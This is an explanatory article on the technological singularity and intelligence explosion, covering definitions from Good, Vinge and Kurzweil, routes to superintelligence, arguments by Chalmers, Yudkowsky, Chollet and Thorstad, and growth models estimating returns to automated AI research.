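# Catalysts for a technological singularity: what would trigger an intelligence explosion, and whether it was foreseeable

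## The candidate triggers and what each would have to do

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which humans can no longer predict or control technological change. Most writers who use the term expect greater-than-human intelligence to drive the change, in machines, enhanced people or some combination of the two. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, gave the word its present meaning. He told the interviewer Jayme Lynn Blaschke that he first used it this way at an artificial intelligence conference in 1982. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, acknowledged an earlier use by John von Neumann, who in the 1950s saw progress approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race".

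An intelligence explosion is a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in machine or human intelligence. The statistician I. J. Good introduced the phrase in 1965, reasoning that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) counts both an AI that works on its own files and one that builds an entirely new system as recursive self-improvement. Takeoff is the period from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI, and people call it fast or slow depending on its length. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) puts most of these terms in causal order, with recursive self-improvement as the mechanism, the intelligence explosion as the process and the singularity as the end state.

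Writers use "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion" inconsistently. Some call any technology that contributes to its own improvement recursively self-improving, which, as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out, could describe almost any technology in human history. The same paper defines an intelligence explosion very strictly, as AI capabilities going to infinity in finite time. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, apply the term to any feedback loop in which improving AI makes AI progress very fast, without specifying how fast. Because the definitions differ this much, two people could agree on everything that happened in a future year and still disagree about whether it included an intelligence explosion.

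### Three meanings of "singularity"

The word "singularity" covers three different ideas, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of machine superintelligence, separated in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

One candidate is steadily accelerating change, an idea whose best-known advocate is the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that each stage of technology supplies the tools for the next, so the rate of progress doubles about every decade. He estimated that the world would make a century of progress, at the 2001 rate, in 25 years. He wrote that the singularity would look like a rupture to people living through it, but that growth would be mathematically finite and continuous.

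Vinge used "singularity" to mean a limit to prediction. People cannot foresee what a much better mind will do, just as a weak chess player cannot foresee a champion's moves, so forecasts stop working once such minds shape events. Vinge (2005) explained that he had borrowed the word from mathematics, where it marks a point at which some regularity breaks down, without anything necessarily becoming infinite. Kurzweil disagreed with him about this limit and thought people could still say meaningful things about life after the singularity.

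In Good's idea of runaway self-improvement, intelligence produces technology, and a feedback loop begins once technology produces greater intelligence. Yudkowsky compared the strong version, in which each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, to a nuclear chain reaction.

Yudkowsky argued mainly that the modest versions of these ideas support one another but the strong versions conflict. Anyone who extends today's trend in computer chips to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, claims to predict what Vinge called unpredictable. They also assume, contrary to Good's idea, that the smarter minds won't change the trend.

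The choice of meaning also determines what could count as a trigger. Kurzweil's curve runs smoothly from the first cells to the present, and nothing sets it off. For Vinge, the trigger is the arrival of a superhuman mind, however slowly events move afterwards. The economist Robin Hanson complained in *Singularity* (1998) that this concept came down to "big changes will come when we get superhumans" and left out Vinge's own views on speed and timing. Only Good's meaning makes the trigger a specific event, the closing of a loop, that an observer could look for in advance.

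### The routes

In a 1993 paper, Vinge named four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might arise. Researchers might build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a single superhuman entity. The interface between a person and a computer might become so intimate that the user could reasonably be considered superhuman. Or biologists might find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

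He grouped the network and interface routes as "intelligence amplification", a term that now usually covers any way of raising human abilities, including biological methods. He thought amplification was very likely an easier route than pure AI, because in humans evolution has already solved the hardest development problems. His examples ranged from human-computer chess teams to direct links into the brain. He thought a link carrying even 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients. He was far less hopeful about a high-bandwidth link that added to the brain's existing channels, and speculated that it might have to be in place while the embryo's brain was forming.

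His list changed over the years. Vinge (2010) left out biology, remarking that biological life "doesn't have legs" in this context, and added "Digital Gaia", a world of networked sensors and processors embedded in everyday objects. In an interview with Marshall in *Time Will Tell*, he restored the biomedical route, for a total of five. He expected the routes to develop at the same time and to mix.

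The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew up the other standard list in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He used the word to mean any intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest, according to the study guide *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*. His five paths to it are AI, whole brain emulation, biological enhancement, brain-computer interfaces, and networks and organizations. Whole brain emulation, the main addition, means scanning a brain in enough detail to run a working copy of it on a computer. It would produce a machine mind without anyone having to understand how intelligence works, and an emulated researcher could be copied or sped up like any other software.

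Bostrom also ranked the paths, which Vinge had mostly avoided doing. According to *SRG 4*, a later guide from the same reading group, he thought brain-computer interfaces were unlikely to produce superintelligence because surgery carries health risks, eyes and hands are already hard to beat for getting information in and out, and the brain is probably the bottleneck, the part that cannot speed up as fast as the rest and so limits the whole. He expected brain emulation and biological enhancement to arrive after enough incremental progress, but thought the path to AI was less clear and possibly abrupt. He thought most of the paths would end in machine superintelligence, whichever came first.

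Both men found the length of their lists reassuring because if many projects could lead to superhuman intelligence, the failure of one matters less. A commenter in the reading group replied that there are not many paths and that they are not independent. Vinge had conceded part of this in 1993, when he noted that every route on his list except the biological one depends on better computer hardware. The list is narrower in *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that considers four pathways to superintelligence, all starting from human-level AI: more scale, new AI paradigms, large collectives of AI agents, and recursive improvement.

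Molecular nanotechnology, the building of things atom by atom, is sometimes listed as a candidate. Vinge's definition excludes it, because he called superhumanity "the essence of the Singularity". Without superhumanity, he wrote, the world would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". Good's loop leads to the same conclusion, because even if a factory could assemble anything from atoms, a person would still have to decide what it should make and design the next factory. Change might be enormous, but it would move at the speed of human thought, and people could in principle follow it. Nanotechnology could matter indirectly, by making much better computers or brain scanners, but then the trigger would be the mind it helped to create.

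### Triggers, conditions and speed

The same reasoning separates a trigger, which starts the self-reinforcing rise, from the conditions that make it possible. Computing power, money and data are conditions, however fast they grow. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year computing per dollar improves about 1.5-fold, spending on hardware grows about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result about threefold. Together, these give roughly a tenfold yearly rise in "effective compute", or a factor of ten billion if the trends held for a decade. Human engineers and investors can supply all of that growth without any machine improving another. A shortage of good training data could delay a runaway, but a surplus would not start one.

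Algorithms are hard to classify. Better algorithms are one more condition for an intelligence explosion while people find the improvements, but the same improvements become part of the feedback loop when AI systems find them. A chart of algorithmic progress may look the same for some time before and after this change.

Vinge distinguished a soft takeoff, lasting years, from a hard one that might take less than 100 hours and give no obvious warning. He did not tie either speed firmly to a route. He thought the internet route was a plausible soft takeoff, while the others could be soft or hard, perhaps depending on whether an arms race was under way. Davidson and colleagues give a similarly wide range, from months to decades, for the handover from human-driven to AI-driven progress.

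### Three tests for a candidate

To start an explosion in Good's sense, any of these developments would have to pass three tests: closure, cycle time and returns.

A process has closure if the improved product does the next round of improving. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes how this would work in software. AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce as they get better and faster at AI research, and that workforce produces better AI systems, which enlarge it further. Getting better at some other task is not enough. A chess program that learns to play stronger chess does not get better at writing chess programs. Closure is not limited to machines. One member of the Bostrom reading group rewrote Good's argument with "person" in place of "machine" and asked whether it still worked. The rewritten argument still meets the closure condition,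 since cleverer geneticists could presumably devise better enhancements.

Cycle time, the length of one round, differs enormously among the candidates. Davidson and colleagues put the main delay for AI software at about three months, the time needed to train a new leading model. Improved chip designs take many months to reach factories and yield useful numbers of chips, and new chip factories take years. An enhanced child needs about two decades to become a researcher. Bostrom discussed shortening the biological cycle through iterated embryo selection, which would fit many rounds of genetic selection into a single human generation, though the resulting children would still need to grow up.

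The question of returns is whether each round's gain outpaces the rising difficulty of the next. Davidson and colleagues say that if doubling research input more than doubles output, the next doubling arrives sooner than the last. Researchers often write the number of output doublings per input doubling as r, and fully automated research speeds up when r is above 1. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar threshold with a different model, in which self-amplification begins when gains in research ability carry over from one development cycle to the next faster than the remaining problems get harder. This threshold does not correspond to any particular level of intelligence.

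If AI capability doubles in the first year and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, the doublings take 1 year, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and infinitely many fit within two years. Mathematicians call this kind of growth hyperbolic, and Genewein and colleagues note that only hyperbolic growth contains a true singularity. If every doubling takes a year, growth is exponential, and if each takes longer than the last, the growth rate falls. Real systems reach physical limits long before infinity, so even growth that starts out hyperbolic would normally level off into an S-shaped curve.

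Chip design shows why all three tests are needed. Engineers use computers to design better chips, which go into faster computers, which help to design the next chips. This loop has run for decades without an explosion. The usual explanation is that ideas run out, and there is good evidence that they get harder to find. Bloom, Jones and colleagues calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the density of a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

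Yet an 18-fold increase is only a little over four doublings of the research workforce. Over the same period, chip density doubled more than twenty times, or about once every two years. That is about five doublings of output for each doubling of researchers, which agrees with the historical figure that Davidson and colleagues give for computing per dollar against all spending on hardware research. They expect the ratio to be lower for thinking work alone and to fall as chips approach physical limits. Even so, the chip loop seems to have passed the test of returns. It failed on closure because, although faster chips took over some of the routine work, the extra researchers were people, whom universities trained and companies hired at the ordinary human pace. Chips therefore kept improving at a roughly steady exponential rate. The cycle was also slow, but that would only have delayed an explosion.

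The table sets out, for each candidate, what would have to do the next round of improving and what kinds of evidence exist.

| Candidate | What would do the next round | Kinds of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI that improves AI software | AI systems working as researchers | Philosophical argument, economic models, experiments with AI agents, measurements inside AI companies, expert surveys |
| AI that improves or builds chips | AI chip designers, later robots in factories | Industry records of cost, performance and research effort |
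| Biological enhancement | Enhanced people working as scientists | Genetic studies, medical trials, long-run records of test scores |
| Brain-computer interfaces | People with implants | Clinical trials in patients |
| Whole brain emulation | Emulated researchers | Brain mapping and simulation, mostly in small animals |
| Networks, organizations and human-AI teams | The group as a whole | Experiments on team performance, the history of institutions |
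| Networks or embedded devices that "wake up" | The network itself | Analogy and fiction |

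## Philosophical arguments for and against an intelligence explosion

Good opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), a paper that most later writers date to 1965, by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. His argument for an intelligence explosion takes up only three sentences, and supporters and critics alike still start from them. It has four steps:

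1. An ultraintelligent machine can far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Step 1 is a definition, and Good supposes that someone builds a machine that fits it. Step 2 is hard to deny, and step 3 follows. If people designed the first such machine, and it is a better designer than they are, it can design something better than itself, which gives one improvement.

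Step 4 is the one doubtful step, though Good called it unquestionable. It needs a long run of improvements that don't shrink too quickly, and the first three steps don't guarantee one. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, that machine designs one 5% more intelligent, and the percentage gain keeps halving. Every machine is more intelligent than its designer, but intelligence levels off about 21% above that of the first machine.

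In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), the philosopher David Chalmers recounts a parody of Good's argument suggested by a teacher in one of his audiences. A superteacher would be someone who surpasses every existing teacher at all teaching activities. Training teachers is one of those activities, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Few people expect one, presumably because a teacher who is 10% better does not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching. Anyone who accepts Good's argument has to explain why designing machines is different.

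### Chalmers's repair

Chalmers (2010) had tried to supply the missing step two years earlier, in *The Singularity*, by dividing the argument into three premises. The first is that people will build human-level AI. The second is that AI of greater than human level, which he called AI+, will follow soon after. The third is that AI+ will soon lead to AI++, which is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He allowed centuries for the first premise and decades for each of the others. All three hold only if there are no "defeaters", such as wars, shortages or a decision not to build the next system.

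Chalmers's argument that human-level AI would lead to AI+, or AI above the human level, relied on extendible methods, which people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary human reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but parents cannot adjust it to produce geniuses. Brain emulation has a similar limitation because, past a certain point, improving an emulation only makes it a more faithful copy of the same brain. Machine learning is extendible, since engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. This step of the argument requires only enough extendibility to take machines just past the human level.

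The step from AI+ to AI++ rests on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, which says that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a 10% gain always leads to at least another 10%, the gains compound, and 49 generations of machines are enough for a hundredfold increase. At 50% per generation, it takes 12. Chalmers added that the thesis needs to hold only for one type of system, over enough generations to reach superintelligence.

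Chalmers also showed that the argument doesn't require intelligence to be a single quantity. It requires some ability, such as programming, to amplify itself, and the abilities people care about, such as doing science, to rise along with it. This matters because AI may not advance evenly. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* endorses the philosopher Schneider's critique of the assumption that AI progresses in a line from narrow systems to human level to superintelligence. Schneider describes "savant" systems that are superhuman at some tasks and far below people at others. A savant would not meet Good's definition, which requires superiority at everything, but it could still start the process Chalmers describes if it were good enough at designing AI.

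### Returns on reinvested thinking

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, framed the same problem as one of investment and asked about "returns on cognitive reinvestment". An AI reinvests when it uses some of its thinking to develop faster computers or better algorithms, which let it think more. To describe the possible outcomes, he borrowed k from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. He said he was starting with a simple process, not arguing by analogy.

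If k is well below 1, the result is a "fizzle". Each further gain in performance takes exponentially more computing power, and even millions of artificial John von Neumanns accomplish only a little more than one would. If k is slightly above 1, the result is "combustion", which resembles the steady growth of the world economy. AI systems gradually take over more of the work, and growth speeds up continuously. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, whom he debated at length about how sudden the change would be. An "explosion" requires both k well above 1 and improvements that an AI can make quickly, without waiting for new chip factories.

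Yudkowsky drew his evidence for the last possibility from human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, which suggests that better brains did not become exponentially harder to produce. He called this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". Even a careful version would be based on the returns to natural selection, and engineers might face quite different ones.

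In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom modeled the rate at which a system's intelligence improves as "optimization power" (the quality-weighted design effort that goes into it) divided by "recalcitrance" (the system's resistance to improvement). If effort rises in proportion to the system's intelligence and resistance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, though possibly quite slowly. To get an explosion, Bostrom assumed that resistance falls as the system becomes more intelligent. Thorstad (2024) reports in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that, under this model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

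Chalmers, Yudkowsky and Bostrom thus identified nearly the same unknown, which is how large a further improvement each improvement makes possible. The economists' r is another way to measure it.

### Why they expect the trigger to be AI

Chalmers accepted that Good's reasoning could apply to enhanced people as well as to machines. He still expected biological enhancement to be "at best a first stage", because brains are limited in speed and possibly in architecture. Yudkowsky favoured AI for related reasons.

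The simplest advantage an AI would have over humans is that it can be copied. Every newborn has to learn from the beginning, whereas a developer can copy a trained AI along with everything it has learned, so one improvement can reach a whole workforce at once. An AI can also gain speed by designing faster processors, running on them, and then designing the next ones sooner. Chalmers credited this argument about speed to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, who published it in 1985, and pointed out that speed could in principle rise without any rise in intelligence.

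Yudkowsky gave most weight to an AI's access to its own design. People have long reinvested the gains from agriculture, science and computers, but have never been able to use them to enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or rewrite the basic algorithms of thought. An AI could do the equivalent of all three. He concluded that its growth should be much faster than any in human history.

An AI's access to its own files may be a smaller advantage than it looks, because the AI might not understand them. The engineer Igor Aleksander objected that designing a greater intelligence requires complete self-knowledge. Chalmers replied that machine learning and artificial evolution can produce intelligence without it. That answers Aleksander, but it also means that an AI that trained its successors would be using much the same method as human engineers. Its main advantages would then be its speed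 and the ability to be copied, which an emulated human brain would also have.

The case for AI over biology is therefore strongest as a claim about where most of the growth in intelligence would happen, and it leaves open what would start that growth. If biologically enhanced scientists found the algorithm that unenhanced scientists had missed, biology would have triggered the explosion, even if machines produced nearly all the growth afterwards.

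### Do many routes make the event more certain?

Vinge and Bostrom both listed many routes, and the number of routes made them more confident that one would succeed. To illustrate how much the number can matter, suppose there are four independent routes, each with a 30% chance of success. The chance that all four fail is 0.7⁴, or about 24%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 76%.

According to Vinge, all the routes except the biological one need better computer hardware, so they are not independent. Suppose there is a 50% chance that hardware improves enough, and each of the three routes that need it has a 60% chance of success if it does and none if it doesn't. Each route then still has a 30% chance overall, and the chance that at least one of the three succeeds is 47%. Adding an independent biological route with a 30% chance raises the total to 63%. If the biological route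 depended on hardware in the same way, the total would be 49%.

Even these figures cover only the arrival of a superhuman mind. An explosion also requires that mind to be able to produce a better one, and so on, whichever route led to it. If the returns to design effort are too low for any kind of mind, adding more routes doesn't make an explosion more likely. For instance, a 50% chance that returns are high enough would reduce the original 76% to 38%.

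Someone who believed the first set of numbers would be fairly confident that some route would succeed, but would give each route only a 30% chance. Adding more routes makes it easier to foresee an intelligence explosion but harder to predict which route will trigger it.

### Chollet: intelligence depends on its surroundings

François Chollet, who created the Keras deep-learning software, argued in "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" that intelligence depends on more than a brain. It also requires a body, an upbringing, a language, tools and a particular kind of problem. As evidence, he said that children who grow up in the wild never develop human language, that a gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have had a few thousand words and no writing, and that people with exceptionally high IQs today do not gain exceptional power over the world. He concluded that a better brain in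 the same surroundings would achieve little more, just as a faster conveyor belt does not by itself raise a factory's output.

Chollet also argued from history, writing in a passage quoted by Mind Matters (2018) that billions of human brains have come and gone and none has designed an intelligence greater than itself. He thought civilization may eventually do so, using books, computers and centuries of accumulated science, but he expected each resulting AI to be as incapable as a single person of designing a greater intelligence alone. He also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which proves that no problem-solving method beats random chance across all possible problems. He took this to mean that general intelligence does not exist.

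Yudkowsky answered Chollet point by point in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He wrote that the no free lunch theorem averages over every possible world, including worlds without any pattern, whereas in the real world the past is a guide to the future. For example, a program that estimates a coin's bias from earlier flips does slightly worse than one that always predicts heads with 73% probability if the coin has exactly that bias, but much better on most other coins. The program that estimates the bias is therefore more general in a useful sense.

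He also denied that the most intelligent people show the limits of intelligence, since all human brains share nearly the same design. The cleverest chimpanzee's failure to build a rocket is no evidence of whether humans can. No person could reinvent Go strategy alone and then defeat the world's best players, but the program AlphaGo Zero did this after three days of playing against itself. Chalmers answered that developers can build in bodies and culture, for example by giving an AI a robot body and the company of other intelligent systems.

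AlphaGo Zero is good evidence that human performance is not an upper limit for machines. It is weaker evidence about AI research, because Go gave the program the kind of environment that Chollet considered necessary. The program had complete rules, learned the result as soon as each game ended, and could play as many practice games as it could use. A researcher testing a new way to train AI, by contrast, may need a lot of computing time to learn whether it works. Yudkowsky accepted that any mind needs some experience of its problem, but he disagreed with Chollet about how much, and rejected the assumption that gathering it would make progress slow.

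The failure of lone geniuses to design a greater intelligence is not a strong objection to an intelligence explosion. Chollet agreed that a large community with good tools may be able to do so, and developers can run many copies of an AI together, which makes the AI more comparable to a research community than to one person.

### Chollet: friction

Chollet's other objection, which does not depend on the nature of intelligence, is that self-improving systems are common and do not explode. For example, he wrote, robots help to make better robots, and investors use their profits to make more profits. In *François Chollet*, an AI Podcast interview clip, he said recursive self-improvement is real but typically not explosive, because improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck. His main example is science, where researchers train longer and specialize more narrowly as knowledge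 grows. He judged that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950.

Yudkowsky broadly agreed that recent scientific progress has been linear. He blamed human institutions and human brains, which cannot hold all of a growing field or copy their knowledge into the next generation. He expected intelligent agents to find ways around most bottlenecks, as people have done throughout economic history. He also rejected Chollet's claim that self-improving systems cannot grow exponentially in practice, citing the world economy as a counterexample.

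The economic example does refute that claim, but it doesn't support an explosion, because it shows steady exponential growth, which Yudkowsky himself had called combustion in 2013. He made another concession in his reply to Chollet, where he guessed that if researchers' brains ran a thousand times faster, AI progress might speed up only 50-fold, since they would still have to wait for computers to run their experiments. By that guess, 95% of the potential speedup would be lost. Even with so severe a bottleneck, a 50-fold acceleration would be enormous by ordinary standards.

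### Thorstad: the growth assumptions

The philosopher David Thorstad conceded much more than Chollet did, accepting for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. He questioned whether their intelligence could then keep growing at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude greater than that of people. Sustained accelerating growth is rare, so he thinks the claim needs unusually strong evidence. World population had been growing at an accelerating rate when a well-known 1960 model implied that it would become infinite by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

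Thorstad's main reason for doubting an intelligence explosion is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research yielded more than 40 approved drugs, but by the 2000s it yielded less than one. Replacing human researchers with AI would not remove this problem, because the easiest ideas would already have been found. Thorstad also argues that bottlenecks would limit growth. If nine-tenths of a process can be sped up without limit and the rest can't be sped up at all, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. Physical limits would eventually slow growth too, as they already do with transistors only about ten atoms wide.

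In 2010, Chalmers named diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to the argument for an intelligence explosion. He answered that small differences in ability can produce large differences in results. His example was Alan Turing, who was only somewhat better at design than an average person, yet designed a computer while the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replied that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still available. He also objected that Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at design, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent and still unable to do what he did.

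Thorstad has the stronger case in this exchange, and Chalmers had already admitted in 2012 that he had no knockdown argument. Chalmers was disappointed that none of the 26 articles responding to his paper had focused on the proportionality thesis, because he suspected that the whole case might depend largely on it. His fallback was that even if machines could not become much more intelligent than people, they could become faster and more numerous. A system that did in one second what the Manhattan Project did in five years would be far beyond any human institution.

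The evidence that ideas are getting harder to find is also less decisive than it appears. Thorstad cites Bloom and colleagues' finding that the productivity of chip research fell eighteen-fold, but the chip loop seems to have passed the test of returns despite that fall.

The history of chips also complicates Thorstad's criticism of Bostrom. Bostrom based his case for falling resistance on the assumption that chips improved under roughly constant effort, and Thorstad is right that effort was not constant. But after twenty doublings, the next one adds about a million times as many transistors as the first did. If it takes only 18 times the effort, the effort per added transistor has fallen steeply. Bostrom's ratio then still gives faster-than-exponential growth, provided that design effort rises in proportion to the number of transistors.

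The argument then depends on whether intelligence grows as fast as hardware improves, and here Thorstad's objection is stronger. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites research by Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reserve modelling.

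Part of this pattern comes from the choice of scale. Chess and Go ratings are logarithmic, so a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one, and an 800-point lead about a hundred to one. A steady rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Chalmers had warned that almost any measure on which his argument succeeds can be rescaled into one on which it fails, so choosing convenient units can neither prove nor disprove an explosion. The useful measure for the feedback loop is how much AI research a system can do.

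Thorstad's conclusion is also narrower than his title suggests. He concedes that diminishing returns may not severely threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. His tenfold limit applies to speed, and at ten times the normal speed a decade of progress would take one year. Such a burst would fall well short of the hypothesis he rejects, but Davidson and colleagues could still call it an intelligence explosion.

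### What argument alone can settle

Yudkowsky contrasted the state of this debate with the first self-sustaining nuclear reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Fermi had calculated in advance that the pile of uranium and graphite would become critical between its 56th and 57th layers. The team ran it for 28 minutes with k, the average number of further fissions caused by each fission, at 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. Most of the neutrons appear at once, but the reaction also needed the small fraction that arrive late to keep going. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

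Fermi could calculate whether a nuclear chain reaction would sustain itself because he understood uranium and neutrons. As Yudkowsky acknowledged, nobody understands thinking well enough to do the same for AI. Philosophers can show that the outcome depends on k, the return to each improvement, and on how long that return lasts before something that can't be sped up limits progress. They can't determine whether k is 0.9 or 1.1 without measurement.

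## Mathematical models of AI improving AI

Most recent models of an intelligence explosion adapt an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research drives economic growth. In the version for AI, A is the level of software, which starts at 1. When A reaches 10, developers need only a tenth of the computing to get the same result. Software improves at a yearly rate of

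g = g0 × R^λ × A^(−β)

where g0 is the rate at the start and R is research effort relative to the start. The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated work. If λ is 0.9, doubling the number of researchers raises the pace by 87%, not 100%, because some of them repeat one another's work. The exponent β (beta) stands for rising difficulty. If β is 0.6, each doubling of A slows progress by about a third unless effort grows.

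Suppose software triples in a year at the starting rate, so that g0 is 1.10. With these invented exponents, a company has to roughly double its research effort every year to keep software tripling. Software then grows 1.5 times as fast as effort, which matches the ratio r = λ/β. Researchers can therefore estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software by the growth rate of effort, if progress has been steady.

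Full automation ties R to A. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as efficient lets a company run twice as many AI researchers. R then equals A, and the equation becomes

g = g0 × A^(λ−β)

Each improvement speeds up the next if λ is larger than β, so that r is above 1, and slows it if λ is smaller. The table shows the pace, as a multiple of the starting rate, for the first example, where r is 1.5, and for another where λ is 0.48 and r is 0.8.

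| Years after full automation | Pace, r = 1.5 | Software level, r = 1.5 | Pace, r = 0.8 | Software level, r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 3.8 | 0.88 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 36 | 0.79 | 7.0 |
| 2.5 | 5.7 | 330 | 0.75 | 11 |
| 3 | 100 | 4.6 million | 0.72 | 16 |
| 5 | No value | No value | 0.60 | 68 |

With r at 1.5, each doubling takes 81% as long as the one before. The pace reaches ten times its starting rate after about 2.7 years, and the formula diverges at about 3.0 years. With r at 0.8, the pace falls to about 60% of its starting rate after five years. Software is 68 times better by then, compared with about 240 times if it had kept tripling every year.

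The table assumes that AI researchers at first accomplish only as much as the people they replace, but they might accomplish far more. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (September 2026), Alan Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. AI systems have used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours, so 10 trillion tokens would match the daily work of about 20 million researchers. The figure could be ten times too high or too low, and it assumes that expert-level systems would cost no more to run than today's.

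Even a much smaller jump, in which automation multiplied research effort by 100 at once, would immediately raise the pace in the r = 0.8 example ninefold. The pace would then decline, but under the formula it would take almost seven years to return to its old rate, and by then software would have improved a hundred-million-fold. An r below 1 therefore rules out self-sustaining acceleration but allows a very large burst. The supply of chips would limit such a burst, because chips that are running AI researchers can't run experiments at the same time.

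### Why no real system reaches infinity

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord of Oxford University doubts that anyone in the field expects A to become infinite. The formula diverges because it treats improvement as continuous, with each gain feeding instantly into the next. In practice, the next round can't start until an AI system has found an improvement and someone has built or trained the next system. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time.

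If each round of improvement takes at least a day, a year has room for at most 365 rounds. Each adds a finite amount, so the total gain is finite, however large the individual gains are. A curve can reach infinity in a limited period only if the rounds shorten fast enough for infinitely many to fit into it. Halving the length of each successive round is fast enough, but rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on are not, because their total length grows without limit. If the rounds do shorten fast enough, even small gains are sufficient, as long as their sum has no upper bound.

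Ord thinks it highly unlikely that anyone could bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. He considers it plausible that progress would be exponential at first, at the speed of human research, and then faster than exponential as AI takes over and generations get shorter. Once generations can't get any shorter, growth would become exponential again, at a much faster rate than at first, and then level off as software approaches some ceiling. The ceiling might be the best that silicon chips or neural networks can do, or the limit of the available training data, and it could be far below the most intelligent system that physics allows.

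Under this analysis, an explosion is harder to recognize from early measurements. Growth of 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after is faster than exponential, but continuing that pattern would never lead to infinity. An observer also can't infer the outcome from today's value of r, which Ord defines as 1 + λ − β, because r may change as software improves. (This r passes 1 at the same point as λ/β.) Ord adds that progress could become dangerous without any explosive curve, if AI simply made research ten times faster.

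### Estimates of r

Most of this debate relies on estimates from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They used historical records from three subfields of AI research to compare improvements in software with the growth in research labour, which they measured by the number of people who had published papers in each subfield. Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9.

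Chan and colleagues give wide 90% intervals of 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, and two of the three include values well below 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares published estimates and attributes the highest interval to language models. It also includes estimates by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden for computer vision and by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Ho for computer chess. The table shows these estimates alongside Tadepalli's own. The ranges come from different statistical methods and are only roughly comparable.

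| Estimate | Subject | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Tadepalli | Computing needed to run AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, calculated how fast an explosion would be if Ho and Whitfill were right. Averaged over the three subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. Each doubling of software then raises the pace of progress by 31%, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long. If the first takes 4.5 months, as recent estimates for training efficiency suggest, nine doublings take about 17 months. By then, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about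 five weeks. If the formula held indefinitely, it would diverge at about 19 months.

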